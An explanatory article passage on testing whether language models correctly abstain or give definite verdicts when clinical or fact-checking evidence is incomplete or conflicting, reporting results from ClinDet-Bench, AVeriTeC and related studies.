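Adding a second judge from another developer gives less protection against wrong verdicts than it seems to. The 27B Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4 31B were both wrong on 124 of the 300 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of those. Anyone who uses a model to judge other models' answers should first test the judge on matched pairs, in which the answer is the same but one version of the source has the supporting fact removed.

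### When the missing item can't change the conclusion

Incomplete evidence can still be sufficient. Doctors use the CHADS₂ score to estimate stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. The table shows three patients aged 65 without heart failure, whose diabetes status is missing from their notes.

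| Patient | Points without diabetes | Possible total | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous stroke, no hypertension | 2 | 2 or 3 | High risk |
| Hypertension, no previous stroke | 1 | 1 or 2 | Unable to determine |
| Neither | 0 | 0 or 1 | Not high risk |

The same item is missing for all three patients, but it matters only for the one with hypertension. Abstaining on the other two would be a false alarm that could delay treatment or lead to unnecessary tests. In general, the conclusion is settled if the lowest possible total reaches the threshold or the highest possible total falls short of it.

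*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to 16 clinical scores. A physician wrote 188 cases: 64 with complete information, 60 with incomplete information that still settled the answer, and 64 with incomplete information that left it open. The researchers tested eight models, all available by the end of 2025. For each model, they used only the scores it had explained correctly beforehand. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for five of the models when given the plainest prompt.

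| Model | Complete | Incomplete but settled | Incomplete and open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 90% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 98% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 95% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 83% | 64% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on the open cases, but GPT-4o got 29% of the settled cases wrong, compared with 5% for Claude. A test in which every incomplete case calls for abstention would not have shown this difference.

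A prompt that stressed the harm of wrong answers raised Llama's score on open cases from 64% to 75% but lowered its score on settled ones from 83% to 74%. The evidence for such a trade-off across models is weaker. In an earlier version of *ClinDet-Bench* with 94 cases, scores on the two kinds of incomplete case had a correlation of −0.45 (p = 0.027). With 188 cases, it was −0.35 (p = 0.097). Each correlation is based on 24 points from eight models with three prompts each, so the points aren't independent.

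With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model filled in missing information with a plausible value in 186 of the 245 errors that the physician classified, often by treating an unmentioned condition as absent. In another 41, it abstained or chose the more severe verdict simply because something was missing.

In a follow-up test, Watanabe and colleagues showed the models worked examples of the range calculation, using a different clinical score. Every model then got at least 88% of the open cases and 89% of the settled ones right. GPT-5.2 went from 9% to 96% on open cases and from 90% to 94% on settled ones. The rise in both suggests that it got better at telling the two kinds of case apart, not just more cautious. These results give some reason to doubt the paper's claim that current models find it fundamentally hard to consider every possible value of a missing item.

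The examples also showed the models how to score an unmentioned item, which was marked "0 or 1". Many doctors mention only the conditions a patient has, so a model that treats an unmentioned condition as absent may be following an ordinary convention. The plain prompt didn't rule out that interpretation. A tester can remove the ambiguity by writing "diabetes status unknown" in the notes. The low scores still matter for anyone who types incomplete notes into a model without instructions, because the model may fill in missing information without flagging it.

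### Missing and conflicting evidence

Evidence can also fail to settle a claim because some of it supports the claim and some contradicts it. One claim in AVeriTeC is that the United States has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The annotators found that emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007 but rose in 2018, and labelled the evidence conflicting.

The test for a missing value also works for conflicting values. Suppose the ferry leaves at 9:40 and the notice gives two crossing times, 35 and 50 minutes, so the ferry could arrive at 10:15 or 10:30.

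| Notice | "It arrives before 10:20" | "It arrives before 11:00" |
|---|---|---|
| No crossing time | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence |
| 35 and 50 minutes, with no way to choose | Conflicting | Supported |
| 50 minutes, corrected to 35 in a later update | Supported | Supported |

A model is right to abstain when a missing fact could change the verdict. It is also right to abstain when sources lead to different verdicts and there is no reason to prefer one, such as a later date, a narrower scope or a more reliable source. If the crossing time is missing, the model should next look for it or ask. If there are two crossing times, it should report both and try to find out which is current.

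Xu (2026) argues in *Cherry-pick Override* that retrieving more evidence can't repair a definite verdict on conflicting evidence, because nothing was missing. Xu is right that missing evidence didn't cause the error, since the model had both sides and disregarded one. But another search could still resolve some conflicts, for example by finding the ferry company's correction.

Xu tested whether models use the "conflicting" verdict when it is available. The prompt included a detailed description of that verdict, three examples of it and a rule against picking a side when the evidence was mixed. On 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled conflicting, a panel of three model judges still gave a definite verdict on 28 (18.7%). Four newer judges, tested one at a time, did so on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. For example, the panel ruled the claim that face masks cause hypoxia "refuted", with an average confidence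 of 0.96. The evidence generally refuted the claim for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N95 masks for long periods.

The four judges over-claimed about as often when the evidence was insufficient as when it conflicted, so conflict wasn't a special weakness. Xu then asked them in a new session whether the evidence was materially two-sided, and two judges gave answers that passed checks he had set in advance. Both said the evidence was two-sided in about two-thirds of the conflict cases where they had wrongly picked a side, but in fewer than 12% of the cases where a definite verdict was correct. Much of these two judges' over-claiming therefore came from how they turned their reading of the evidence into a verdict.

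These rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels. The AVeriTeC paper reports substantial agreement between annotators overall but gives no separate figure for the conflicting class. Xu didn't complete his own check of those labels.

When a test has both "conflicting" and "not enough evidence" as verdicts, ruling "conflicting" on a claim that lacks evidence should count as a hit with the wrong reason. Studies differ on this, and Pavlíček and colleagues counted "conflicting" as a definite verdict when they withheld the evidence. The test also needs claims with evidence on only one side, to check whether the model wrongly labels that evidence as conflicting. One method Xu tried had the judge break the problem into parts, and it reduced over-claiming on conflicting evidence partly by labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting too.
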